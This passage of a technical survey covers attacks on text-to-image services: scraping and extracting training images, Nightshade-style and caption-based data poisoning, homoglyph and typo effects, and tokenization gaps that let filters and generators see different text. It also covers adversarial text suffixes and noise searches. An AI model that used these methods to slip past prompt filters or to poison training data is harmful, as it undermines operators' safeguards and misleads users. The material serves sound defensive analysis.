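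Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, replied that he was still investigating. He found it confusing that two accounts could have had such an effect, and said his team had not been scraping, since it used synthetic and other data. If an employee had done it, he wrote, the outage was unintentional and the company had not ordered the collection. These early comments do not establish who ran the script or why. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, sent him information for the investigation. Cartoon Brew's *AI-rony*, which puts the interruption at 24 hours, reports that the two companies handled the rest privately.

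The pairs of prompts and pictures could help a rival train a model, so it matters who collected them and why. The outage, however, harmed Midjourney's customers whether or not anyone intended it. Neither harm required an adversarial prompt, because the script was copying existing pictures.

Rate limits and account monitoring are much more useful here than against prompt stealing, because the data is on the operator's machines. Suppose a gallery allows each account 100 queries a day. One account would need 50 days to make the 5,000 queries that Shen and colleagues made, but 50 accounts could make them in a day, so the limit has to cover groups of accounts that share a payment card, a network or a pattern of requests. If only a few accounts caused the outage, a modest limit on each might have prevented it. Banning a whole company's staff punishes people who had no part in the collection and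 may miss a collector who uses a private account.

### Getting training pictures back out of a model

A script can also try to recover training images that nobody has put on display. A diffusion model does not store these images as files, but it may memorise some of them well enough to generate close copies. Carlini and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million images.

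Models are far more likely to memorise pictures that appear many times in the training data, so the researchers looked for near-duplicates first. Comparing every pair of pictures would have taken about 13 quadrillion comparisons, so they used an approximate method that needed less computation. They then gave the model the captions of the duplicated pictures as prompts, generated many images from each caption and looked for near-identical results. Getting nearly the same image from different starting noise suggests that the model has memorised a training picture.

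In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, the method recovered 1,280 of them, or about 2.6%. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that this result depended on a known, searchable training set and on several models trained on different parts of it. An outsider attacking a commercial service would not have access to either.

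Later researchers removed some of these requirements. In 2023 Webster found memorised pictures from a single denoising step, which avoids generating images in bulk. Others extended extraction to models that take no text, where an attacker has no caption to use as a prompt. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guides generation with a classifier that estimates whether a picture belongs to the training set, and reports recovering hundreds of images from pretrained models. This guidance presumably requires access to the denoising process, so it would not work on a hosted service.

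Under the broad definition, even an ordinary-looking caption is an adversarial prompt if someone submits it to extract a copy of a training image that the operator did not intend to supply. Such a caption contains nothing that a prompt filter is meant to block. On a hosted service, account monitoring could detect someone who submits the same caption hundreds of times, but probably not someone whose method needs few images.

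The operator can also look for signs of memorisation inside the model. Wei and colleagues describe a detector that relies on memorised prompts having an unusually strong effect on the noise estimate, the quantity that classifier-free guidance multiplies. If people can download the model, developers have to apply controls before release. Carlini and colleagues proposed three: removing duplicates from the training data, limiting the influence of any one picture during training (differentially private training), and planting distinctive test pictures, called canaries, to check whether the model reproduces them. The evidence is best for removing duplicates, because extraction succeeded clearly more often when the training data held more copies of a picture.

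### Planted pictures and the number of samples per concept

Companies use crawlers to download pictures and captions from the web for their training sets. An attacker can post pictures made to mislead a model and wait for a crawler to find them. This requires much less access than publishing a poisoned adapter, since the attacker never handles the model. The prompts that later produce bad images are ordinary requests from innocent users, so this attack does not involve an adversarial prompt either.

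*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues that an attacker can poison a single concept in a large image model without controlling a large share of the whole training set. A model learns what a dragon looks like mainly from pictures of dragons and related things, so the attacker has to outweigh only those. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures each, a property the paper calls concept sparsity. Poisoning large image models had long seemed impractical because poisoning a classifier typically takes 5% to 20% of the training data, which would be at least 30 million pictures in a set that size.

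The first test used the crudest attack, which paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The model was trained on a million pictures, about 2,260 of them related to each concept under attack. Human raters judged 82% of the resulting images wrong with 500 mislabelled pairs, and 98% with 1,000.

Nightshade needs fewer pictures and hides the mismatch. It slightly alters a real picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the image model computes features like those of a cat. When the researchers updated existing models with 100,000 new pictures, about 50 Nightshade pictures made 70% to 80% of the generated images wrong, and 200 made more than 84% wrong. Poisoning "dog" also caused wrong images for "puppy" and "husky", so a service cannot solve the problem by replacing one word in the prompt.

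The small numbers depend on the small update. The word "dog" accompanies about 0.1% of the pictures in such data, so an update of 100,000 contains only about 100 clean ones, and 100 poisoned pictures would match them. For models trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that the attack needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept:

$$n_{\text{poison}} \approx 0.02 \, n_{\text{clean}}$$

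About 624,000 pictures in LAION-Aesthetic relate to "dragon", so an attacker would need roughly 12,500 pictures to affect a full training run. This figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, but it suggests that an attacker needs thousands of pictures rather than a hundred.

Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each made the model much worse at everything, and its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. But that took 25,000 pictures, equal to a quarter of a standard 100,000-picture update, so the result does not show that a few planted pictures can ruin a whole model.

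The usual data checks worked poorly. A filter that compares each picture with its caption caught 89% of the crude mislabelled pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's, and it also discarded a tenth of the clean data. Replacing the captions with ones from a captioning model lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6 percentage points, because the model usually still captioned a poisoned picture of a dog as "dog". A model trained on 500 poisoned pictures was still wrong 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

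### Pictures that mislead the caption writer

New captions defeat the crude attack because they replace the false text. Since DALL·E 3, developers who disclose how they label their training pictures have used vision-language models to write captions from the pictures. Researchers showed in 2025 that this step can also be attacked. In an attack they call adversarial mislabeling, they altered pictures of one thing, such as a statue, so that the trainer's own captioning software described another, such as a cat, and created the false pair.

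Three open captioners accepted the false description for 72% of altered pictures in one collection and 91% in another. The researchers then fine-tuned image models on 12,500 pairs, including 125 successfully mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX. With 25 mislabelled pictures per concept, the rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 58%, and with none it was 9%.

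A quarter of the data in the main test was poisoned, which is much more than a crawler would normally collect. A model trained from scratch on about 500,000 text-image pairs is better evidence, because only 2.5% of its data was poisoned (500 pictures per concept) and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. But the researchers had the resources to train only one such model.

Commercial captioners were harder to mislead. Altered pictures worked on Microsoft's 42% of the time and on Google's 45%, so an attacker who posted pictures without testing them would need about 300 to get 125 false captions. Testing them first takes only about five queries per picture, too few to trigger most systems that look for suspicious query patterns. The researchers informed both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

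They also measured what a trainer could do, first against the basic attack and then against one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

| Countermeasure | Basic attack | Adapted attack | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress pictures as JPEGs before captioning | Succeeds 4% of the time | Succeeds 94% of the time | Very small |
| Remove pairs whose picture and caption do not match | Filter removes all poisoned pairs | Filter removes 6% of them | 5% of clean pairs |
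| Choose at random among captions from three models | Not reported | Succeeds 60% of the time | Three captions per picture |
| Clean every picture with a diffusion model | Not reported | 1.7% of altered pictures get false captions | Worse captions; over a quarter of the data lost |

The first two measures are easy enough to be worth using anyway, because a careless attacker may not have prepared for them. The last is impractical at scale. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card, so cleaning 600 million would take a thousand such cards most of a year.

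### The artist and the model trainer

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for people who do not want companies to train on their pictures. A website can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, and an artist can join an opt-out list, but a company may ignore both, and the artist has no reliable way to find out. A poisoned picture gives the company a reason to comply, because a crawler that respects the request never collects the picture. The Nightshade app had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. The code for adversarial mislabeling is also public, and its developers plan a version for artists.

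An artist wants to keep control over the work, and the adversary is a company that can copy anything public. The company wants to protect its model from anyone who can post a picture. Both threat models can accurately describe the same file. Companies can also be the targets of scraping, and Cartoon Brew found it ironic that AI companies that train on artists' copyrighted work object when someone scrapes their own data.

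| Protected asset | Adversary | Adversarial prompt? | Rate limits and account monitoring | Data checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller's prompt | Anyone who sees the sample picture | No | Slow the collection of examples, but do not affect a search at home | Watermarks and noise on the sample help little |
| A gallery and its availability | People who run automated accounts | No | The main control, if limits cover linked accounts | No use against copying |
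| Pictures in a training set | Someone who tries to make the model reproduce them | Usually an ordinary caption; none for models without text input | Can reveal repeated requests to a hosted service | Remove duplicates before training |
| A model's knowledge of a concept | Anyone who posts altered pictures | No | No use, because the poster needs no account with the trainer | The main control, but weak against adapted attacks |
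| An artist's control over their work | The company that runs the crawler | No | The website can slow or block the crawler | A trainer's filter may leave the picture out, as the artist wishes |

Poisoning gives one person limited protection. An artist with 50 pictures of dragons has far fewer than the thousands that poisoning a full training run seems to require, so the deterrent depends on many people altering their pictures. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate on the concepts they poison. If they succeed, some of the harm falls on users who ask for a dragon and get something else. Adversarial mislabeling could also mislead blind people, since the software that describes pictures to them uses similar captioners and might give the same false description.

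A model trainer cannot tell from an image file whether an artist or a vandal altered it, but may not need to. Filtering out altered images protects the model and also keeps the artist's work out of training, as the artist asked. The trainer and the artist are still in conflict if the trainer removes the alteration and trains on the image anyway.

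## How characters, spelling correction, rewriting and tokenization change a prompt

Before a prompt reaches the text encoder, software may standardise its characters, tidy its spacing, correct its spelling, expand its wording, split it into tokens and cut off anything over the length limit. Any of these steps can repair a mistake or introduce one. They also matter for security, because a prompt filter protects the service only if the image model receives the text that the filter approved. This section uses the dog prompt with one extra letter, "A white daog plays with a red ball on the green grass", which ProTIP, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, uses to illustrate a typing error.

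### Different characters that look the same

Unicode, the standard that computers use to store text, gives every character its own number. The Latin A is U+0041, the Greek capital alpha is U+0391 and the matching Cyrillic letter is U+0410. A person usually cannot tell the three apart on a screen, but software treats them as different characters. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs.

Unicode also allows two ways of storing some characters. An é can be a single character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalization converts such variants to one standard form. Hugging Face's *Components*, the documentation for a tokenizer library, lists four such forms: NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD. The forms ending in C join a letter and its accent, while those ending in D separate them. The K forms also replace special versions of a character with the plain one, such as the extra-wide Latin letters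 used in East Asian typesetting. None of the four turns a Greek alpha into a Latin A, because Unicode treats them as different letters, so an operator who normalizes every prompt still has to deal with look-alikes separately.

Replacing one letter in a prompt with a look-alike character can change the whole picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, tested this on unimportant words in simple prompts. DALL-E 2 produced cities in various styles when "A city in bright sunshine" was written in ordinary letters. When the opening A was a Greek alpha, it produced traditional Greek architecture, and two of the pictures resembled Athens. The Scandinavian letter Å produced cities by the water. Changing the o in "A photo of an actress" to a letter from the Korean, Arabic or Oriya script gave the women the stereotyped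 faces, clothes and jewellery of the matching culture.

To measure the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers generated pictures from 30 prompts, with and without a look-alike, using the same random seed. They then compared each picture with a prompt that named the culture outright, such as "a small Greek town":

$$\text{Relative Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s(\tilde{x}_i, z_i) - s(x_i, z_i)}{s(x_i, z_i)}$$

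Here $x_i$ is the picture from the plain prompt, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the picture from the prompt with the look-alike character, $z_i$ is the prompt that names the culture, and $s$ is the CLIP similarity between a picture and a text. If the look-alike raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.26, the relative bias is 30%. All five characters tested had a noticeable effect. The Greek character mainly changed buildings, and the Cyrillic character had the weakest effect overall.

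Struppek and colleagues traced the cause to the text encoder. They measured how strongly CLIP's embeddings associate a script's characters with words for its culture, and repeated the test on a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages. The effect size is in standard deviations, and $p$ is the probability of an association at least that strong if the script made no difference.

| Script | Standard CLIP: effect size ($p$) | Multilingual CLIP: effect size ($p$) |
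|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 (0.0003) | 0.11 (0.42) |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 (0.0003) | −0.46 (0.81) |
| Arabic | 1.81 (0.0003) | −0.24 (0.67) |
| Korean | 1.61 (0.0006) | −0.23 (0.66) |
| African | 1.07 (0.021) | 0.40 (0.24) |

The researchers repeated the picture test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and report that the findings generally hold for the later versions. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder from version 1.5, so the effect is not limited to one set of weights. The multilingual result is encouraging but rests on embeddings alone, since the researchers generated no pictures with that encoder. Today's chat-based image services are also trained on many languages and may be less sensitive to a stray letter, but this study predates them.

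As a repair, the researchers briefly retrained CLIP's encoder so that a prompt with a look-alike character has nearly the same embedding as the ordinary version. The method resembles planting a backdoor in an encoder, with a harmless target. It removed almost all the measured bias and barely affected picture quality (the FID went from 17.05 to 17.22). But the training and the test used the same five characters, all look-alikes of the letter o, and a look-alike of another letter, such as A, would need its own training.

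A simpler control is to scan each prompt for characters from other scripts, then block the prompt, warn the user or replace the characters. Struppek and colleagues point out that blocking or replacing them stops people from writing names and places in their own languages. A scan for non-Latin scripts would also miss Å and ọ, which is used in Vietnamese and several African languages, because Unicode classes both as Latin letters. A milder rule flags only words that mix scripts. It allows a Greek name and catches a Greek letter inside "of", but it misses the altered A in "A city" because "A" is a one-letter word. A warning that highlights the odd character seems the best compromise, particularly when the user has copied the prompt and doesn't know the character is there.

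### Cleaning and lower-casing

CLIP's tokenizer first cleans the text. In the copy of its code included in the open-source library Towhee, this step repairs garbled characters (turning "cafÃ©" back into "café"), replaces web-page codes for symbols such as "&" with the symbols themselves, and reduces any run of spaces to one. The tokenizer then converts everything to lower case. The only change to the dog prompt is that "A" becomes "a".

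These cleaning steps are easy to overlook because they happen inside the tokenizer, after most filters have finished. If someone pastes `dog &amp; ball` from a web page's source, the filter may check `&amp;` while the encoder receives `&`. The difference is harmless here, but a filter that runs before the cleaning does not check the text the encoder receives.

Lower-casing discards information. CLIP receives the same tokens for "a photo of Turkey" and "a photo of turkey", so the capital letter can't help it distinguish the country from the bird. Lower-casing also doesn't remove look-alike characters. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes a lower-casing step that works across scripts, so a Greek capital alpha becomes α. The lowercase form looks much less like an English letter, but this doesn't help anyone spot the substitution because nobody sees the text at this stage.

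The tokenizer for T5, the largest of Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders, keeps capitals and accents by default, according to PaddleNLP's *tokenizer*, which documents another implementation. The same image model can therefore receive "turkey" through one encoder and "Turkey" through another.

Lower-casing also affects how experiments should be interpreted. Gao and colleagues count a change of case as a typing error, and their example of a sound-alike error includes "SKY" for "sky". CLIP's tokenizer converts both spellings to the same token, so that change alone could not affect the Stable Diffusion model they tested.

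### What spelling mistakes do to the picture

Gao and colleagues tested typing errors ("rde" for "red"), look-alike characters ("0n" for "on") and misspellings that sound like the right word. A program first removed each word in turn to find which affected the pictures most. It then made five random changes to the most influential word, kept the one whose pictures differed most from the originals, and moved on to the next word until the difference was large enough or it ran out of steps.

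The experiment used four sets of 100 prompts, one from ChatGPT, one from real users and two from collections of image captions. The table gives simple averages over the four sets for one of the two measures of difference. Before any changes, the images' average CLIP score against the original prompt was 27.3.

| Kind of mistake | Single-character changes per prompt | CLIP score afterwards | Success as judged by people |
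|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 2.6 | 21.8 | 81% |
| Look-alike character | 2.1 | 21.5 | 82% |
| Sound-alike spelling | 5.3 | 21.6 | 82% |

The program generated pictures for only about 18 texts per prompt. With the other measure, it stopped sooner, after fewer than two typing or look-alike changes on average, and still succeeded in 73% to 84% of cases, depending on the prompts.

These rates are high for such small changes, but they come from a program that searched for harmful changes. Random changes did much less harm in the preliminary tests. In their survey, Zhang, Hu and colleagues also raise the familiar objection that a changed text may call for a different picture. This applies less to look-alike characters than to typing errors, since most people would read "a rêd ball 0n green grass" as its writer meant it.

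The random typos in ProTIP are better evidence about honest users. Zhang, Tang and colleagues altered a tenth of the words in each of 36 prompts and tested, in up to five stages, whether the pictures got worse. Judging by their averages, 28% of the typos classified before the last stage were damaging on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 30% on both version 1.4 and SDXL-Turbo, a later model with two text encoders. The share varied widely between prompts. For one prompt that was more robust than average, 87% of typos were harmless.

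The sensitivity to typing errors therefore remained after at least one change of encoder. The evidence for the other two kinds of mistake is thinner. Gao and colleagues ran their full experiment only on Stable Diffusion and added a few example pictures from DALL-E 2. Neither their tests nor ProTIP's covered T5 or the large language models that now process prompts in commercial services. Such models usually handle misspelled text well, so these damage rates probably overstate the problem for them.

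### Whether to correct the spelling

If typos spoil pictures, the obvious remedy is to correct them first. A basic spelling corrector looks up each word in a dictionary. When a typed word $t$ is missing, it lists the dictionary words a change or two away and selects the most probable:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \; P(w)\, P(t \mid w)$$

$P(w)$ is how common the word $w$ is, and $P(t \mid w)$ is the chance that someone who meant $w$ would type $t$. ProTIP's five examples of typing errors show where this works. The last column lists some dictionary words one change away, where swapping two neighbouring letters counts as one change.

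| Error | Typed | Intended | Nearby dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | daog | dog | dog |
| Swapped letters | garss | grass | grass |
| Missing letter | bll | ball | ball, bell, bill, bull, all |
| Neighbouring key | whote | white | white, whole, whose, wrote |
| Wrong letter | rad | red | None needed, because "rad" is a word |

The corrector should repair "daog" and "garss" easily, but it may get "bll" wrong. Suppose that "all" is thirty times as common as "ball", and that dropping the a from "ball" is five times as likely as typing b for the a in "all". The formula then scores "all" six times as high as "ball", and the prompt becomes "a red all on the green grass". The corrector leaves "rad" unchanged because it is in the dictionary.

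Zhang, Tang and colleagues used three free tools, Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer, to correct altered prompts before giving them to the image model. All three improved the results for the main example prompt, and Autocorrect did best over 36 prompts. This is reasonable evidence that correction helps with accidental typos. But the prompts were captions of everyday photographs to which the researchers had added errors, and they did not measure how often the tools damaged prompts that were already correct.

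A spelling corrector could change the meaning of a harmless prompt. It could turn "a portrait of Anya" into "a portrait of any" by deleting one letter, or change "hund", the Norwegian word for dog, to "hunt". It might also split the invented word "puppycorn" into "puppy corn", which could produce a picture of a dog beside corn.

The value of spelling correction depends on who uses the service. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 prompts contain a typo. At ProTIP's rate of about 28%, these typos would spoil 14 pictures, and a corrector that repairs four out of five would save about 11. If another 100 prompts contain a name, a foreign word or an invented word, and the corrector changes a fifth of them, it spoils up to 20 pictures. If only 30 prompts contain such words, it spoils about 6, so it saves more pictures than it spoils. All these figures except the 28% are invented, but an operator could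 measure them from its own traffic.

An operator can also reduce the number of legitimate words that spelling correction changes by mistake. The service can suggest a correction and let the user accept it, as search engines do. It can skip capitalised words, since many are names, but only if the corrector runs before any step that lowercases the text. It can detect the language first and choose a matching dictionary.

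Spelling correction has a narrower use as a defence against deliberate attacks. It can restore a disguised word so that the filter recognises it, but only if it runs before the filter. If it runs afterwards, the filter may approve a meaningless string that the corrector then turns into a word the operator forbids. Correction does not stop correctly spelled harmful requests, such as those that Grok's users typed or the combinations in TwoHamsters.

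### Rewriting by a language model

A language model that rewrites prompts can also correct spelling, using the rest of the sentence to infer that a red "bll" on the grass is probably a ball. It can translate a Norwegian prompt instead of mangling it, and may recognise "Anya" as a name. But it has much more freedom than a spelling corrector to change the request. Asked to improve "a rad ball", it might reasonably write "a red ball" or "a cool, retro-style ball", and only the user knows which is right.

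Rewriting a prompt before filtering it can make the filter more effective, because a plain restatement contains less unusual wording. In the test of political images, converting each prompt to a standard form this way stopped most of the disguised requests.

Rewriting a prompt after the filter adds unchecked words, which may differ each time. Suppose one in a hundred rewrites of a borderline prompt adds a detail the operator forbids. A user who submits the prompt 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one such rewrite ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The service therefore has to check each rewritten text rather than approve the prompt once.

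The original prompt is still worth keeping after it is rewritten. A rewriter may turn an abusive request into a harmless description, which protects the person in the picture but hides what the user was trying to do. If the service checks and logs both versions, it can judge the picture by the final text and the account by the original. Checking both increases wrongful refusals, so an operator might refuse only when the final text fails the check and use the original just to look for patterns of abuse.

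### Splitting words into tokens

A tokenizer can use only the tokens in its fixed vocabulary. *CLIP*, Hugging Face's reference page for the model, gives a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens and describes the tokenizer as "byte-level Byte-Pair-Encoding". The tokenizer first splits a word into bytes, the basic units of computer storage. An English letter takes one byte, a Greek letter two and a Korean character three. The tokenizer then joins neighbouring pieces using a ranked list of merges, which its developers compiled from frequent combinations in a large collection of text.

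A made-up list of three merges shows what happens to the typo:

1. Join "o" and a final "g" into "og".
2. Join "d" and "og" into "dog".
3. Join "d" and "a" into "da".

For "dog", the first merge gives "d" + "og" and the second gives "dog", a single token. For "daog", the first merge gives "d" + "a" + "og". The second cannot apply because the extra "a" separates "d" from "og". The third gives "da" + "og", and the process stops. "Daog" shares three of its four letters with "dog", but the encoder receives no token for "dog".

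With this list for the typo, and assuming that CLIP's real vocabulary has a token for each of the other, very common words, the two versions of the prompt develop as follows:

| Stage | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | A white daog plays with a red ball on the green grass | A white daog plays with a red ball on the green grass |
| After spelling correction | No change | A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass |
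| After lower-casing | a white daog plays with a red ball on the green grass | a white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass |
| Tokens | a, white, **da, og**, plays, with, a, red, ball, on, the, green, grass | a, white, **dog**, plays, with, a, red, ball, on, the, green, grass |
| Count, including a start and an end marker | 15 | 14 |

CLIP's real merges may split "daog" at a different point, but the result is similar. Eleven of the twelve words reach the encoder intact, and it has to recover "dog" from unfamiliar pieces and the context. A white thing playing with a ball on the grass is fairly likely to be a dog, and this kind of context may be why many random typos do no damage. A typo in "red" would be harder to recover from, since a ball can be any colour.

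T5 splits text by another method. Hugging Face's *T5* gives a vocabulary of 32,128 and names the method as Unigram, which assigns each piece a probability and chooses the split with the highest product:

$$\arg\max_{(u_1,\dots,u_m)} \; \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(u_j)$$

The pieces $u_1$ to $u_m$ must spell out the text. If "da" has a probability of 0.001 and "og" 0.0002, the split "da" + "og" scores their product, 0.0000002. A split into four single letters, each with a probability of around 0.005, scores less than a hundredth of that, so the tokenizer chooses the two larger pieces.

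The tokenizers also treat rare characters differently. CLIP's can represent any character by its bytes, while T5's replaces anything outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" token, so the encoder can't tell those characters apart. A stray Greek letter might therefore shift CLIP's encoding toward Greek culture but not T5's. That could make T5 less prone to the cultural shifts that Struppek and colleagues found, but it could also make T5 lose a name that the user wrote on purpose.

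### Cutting off what does not fit

CLIP accepts 77 tokens, including a start marker and an end marker, which leaves 75 for the user's text. In Towhee's copy of the code, a setting determines whether the function raises an error for a longer prompt or truncates it. To truncate, the function keeps the first 77 tokens, replaces the last of these with the end marker, and discards the rest without warning.

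The dog prompt is well under the length limit, but a rewriter can push it over. If the rewriter expands the prompt to 100 tokens and puts "on the green grass" at the end, the last 25 tokens are lost, and the image may show the dog on a carpet instead. The user, who typed only twelve words, would have no reason to suspect a length limit.

T5 can accept longer prompts than CLIP. An older version of its Hugging Face code lists a limit of 512 tokens for every model size, although a developer can set a lower limit for an image service. In a model that uses both encoders, T5 may receive all of a 100-token prompt while CLIP receives only three quarters of it. The grass might still appear, but more faintly or less reliably than if both encoders had received it.

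The prompt filter has a length limit too. If it accepts more text than the generator, the service may refuse to make a picture because of words the generator would never have received. If it accepts less, the end of the prompt goes unchecked. An operator can avoid both problems by rejecting overlong prompts with a clear message or by shortening them before the filter runs.

### When the filter and the generator receive different text

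One weakness across all these steps is that a later step can change text that the filter has already approved. Other software has the same kind of fault when a program checks a file and then opens it after someone has swapped the contents. In an image service, the service's own spelling corrector or rewriter can make the change, so an attacker doesn't have to alter the text after the check.

The other weakness remains even if the text never changes, because a filter and a generator may split the same string into different tokens. Their developers also trained the filter to estimate whether a request breaks a policy, and the generator's encoder to compute what the picture should contain. Li, Wang and Wang reported in *Mind the Gap* (August 2026) that filters and generators represent the same prompt differently, and that this difference can let unsafe requests through.

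The defence against later changes is to normalize the prompt once and check the exact text that the generator receives. Let $N$ stand for all the steps that change the text, including correction, rewriting and shortening. The service computes $x = N(p)$ a single time and uses $x$ for everything that follows:

$$S(p) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } F(x) = 1 \text{ and } C(M(x)) = 1 \\ \text{no image} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

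In practice, the difficulty is that the tokenizer cleans the prompt again after the filter. This is harmless if a second pass changes nothing, that is, $N(N(p)) = N(p)$. NFC normalization has this property, but decoding web codes does not, because one pass can reveal another code. Rewriting by a language model also lacks it, since the model will readily rewrite its own output.

An operator can avoid this problem by running the generator's tokenizer first, converting the tokens back into text and giving that text to the filter. CLIP's tokenizer can do the conversion, and the resulting text is cleaned, lower-cased and, if the prompt was too long, truncated. If a model has several encoders, the filter has to check the text from each. The extra computation is small compared with that needed to generate a picture. Lower-cased text may be slightly harder for a filter to judge, though, because capital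 letters no longer help distinguish surnames from ordinary words.

This rule ensures that the filter checks the same text the generator uses, but the filter may still misjudge that text. Training the filter on the generator's own text embeddings would make the two process prompts more similarly, but the filter would also inherit the encoder's blind spots. The image checker is a better second line of defence because it examines the picture that the generator actually produced.

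## Text embeddings and diffusion latents as points of attack

A text filter cannot check the numbers that the text encoder produces from an approved prompt. Researchers use "latent" for several of the arrays the model computes after encoding, and an attacker may have easy access to one but no access to another.

### Three things that researchers call latent

The cross-attention formula involves all three arrays. Its inputs, in the notation that Wei and colleagues use with slightly different symbols, are

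$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices that training has fixed. The text embedding $c$ comes from the prompt and stays the same throughout the denoising. The diffusion latent $z_t$ is the array that the denoiser cleans, so it changes at every step. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The term $\varphi(z_t)$ is an activation, an intermediate result that the denoiser computes inside one of its layers and normally discards.

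A person has direct access to an array if they can set its numbers. They have indirect access if they can change only an input, such as the prompt, from which the model computes those numbers.

| | Text embedding | Diffusion latent | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it directly | Someone running the model locally; the operator; an intruder on the host machine | The same people | The same people |
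| Who can influence it | Anyone who can change the prompt, including a browser extension or a rewriter | A user who chooses the seed or uploads a picture; whoever altered that picture; anyone who can change the prompt | Anyone who can influence the embedding or the latent; the supplier of an adapter |
| Who cannot | A remote user cannot set its numbers | A remote user who sends only text cannot choose the starting noise | A remote user can neither read nor set them |

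Someone who runs an open model at home can already skip the filters, so direct access adds little to the harm they can do. An intruder on a company's server is more worrying, because they could replace the embedding after the filter had approved the dog prompt, and the logs would still contain a request for a white dog. Only an image checker on a separate machine would be likely to catch the result.

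An operator can also give users direct access by accident. Some open-source software accepts a ready-made embedding or latent in place of a prompt or seed, which helps artists blend two prompts. Remote users can bypass the prompt filter if a hosted service offers them the same options. The simplest control is to accept only text, ordinary image files and perhaps a seed.

### How far a few characters can move the text embedding

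A remote user who cannot set the embedding can still search for text that the encoder turns into a very different one. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, showed how little text this takes. They added a meaningless "word" of five characters to a prompt $p$ and looked for the version $p'$ that solves

$$\min_{p'} \; \cos\big(\tau(p),\, \tau(p')\big)$$

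where $\tau$ is CLIP's text encoder. The search needs white-box access to the encoder but never runs the image model, so the operator of a hosted service would have no queries to notice. An earlier method had needed 10,000 queries per attack.

In a test of 20 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten images per prompt, the average CLIP score against the original prompt was 0.277 for unmodified prompts. Adding five random characters lowered the score to 0.271, or about 2%. The best of three search methods lowered it to 0.203, or about 27%. Most meaningless additions therefore have little effect on the encoder, and finding the exceptions takes a search.

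Part of the explanation is the tokenizer, which can turn a small change in spelling into entirely different tokens. Few real captions end in a string of random symbols, so CLIP's training also did little to make the encoder ignore such strings.

CLIP's processing order may make an addition at the end of a prompt more powerful. CLIP computes each vector from a token and the tokens before it, so the addition cannot change the vectors for "white" or "dog". But Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills all 77 places, using padding after the end marker, and the denoiser can use all of them. If someone adds three tokens to the dog prompt, the end marker and padding fill the 61 places after them, and the vectors in all 61 may change.

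Zhuang and colleagues also removed a chosen object while leaving most of the scene alone. They compared the embeddings of sentences with and without a phrase, found the numbers that the phrase changed most consistently, and searched for an addition to the prompt that changed those numbers. In one example, the attack removed a bicycle from a picture but kept the brick wall behind it. The score for the chosen objects fell from 0.229 to 0.186, a smaller drop than in the unrestricted attack.

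It is hard to tell why such a string changes the image as it does. One addition turned the bicycle picture into something like a scene with the film robot WALL-E, and the researchers wondered whether it was combining with the word "wall" to suggest the name. They tried three plain versions of the name, which scored between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the original prompt's 0.293. The string from the search scored 0.217, so spelling alone doesn't explain the effect.

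These results are of historical interest, since they come from one model with one CLIP encoder. A service that rewrites prompts with a language model might drop the five odd characters.

### Failures that start in the noise

A sound embedding does not guarantee the right picture, because the starting noise also affects the result. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, built a program called SAGE that searches for failures in the prompt, in the embedding of a single token, or in the starting latent. To find failures that come from the noise, it keeps a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat" and looks for a change $d$ that solves

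$$\min_{d} \; D\big(M(p,\, z_T + d)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le d_i \le 1$$

Here $M(p, z_T + d)$ is the picture the model generates from the prompt and the changed noise, and $D$ is a combined score from several image classifiers for how likely the picture is to contain a cat. Each number $d_i$ in the change must stay between −1 and 1. The gradient used to adjust $d$ shrinks as it passes back through the many denoising steps between the picture and the noise. SAGE therefore adds a temporary shortcut from the noise to a later step and removes it before generating the final picture.

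A search like this can easily find pictures that fool the classifiers rather than pictures that really lack a cat. In a small trial with an early set of classifiers, people confirmed only 32.5% of the apparent failures. Adding a classifier trained on outlines raised this to 77.5%. In the main test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the program reported a failure every time, and people confirmed 80.7% of these failures.

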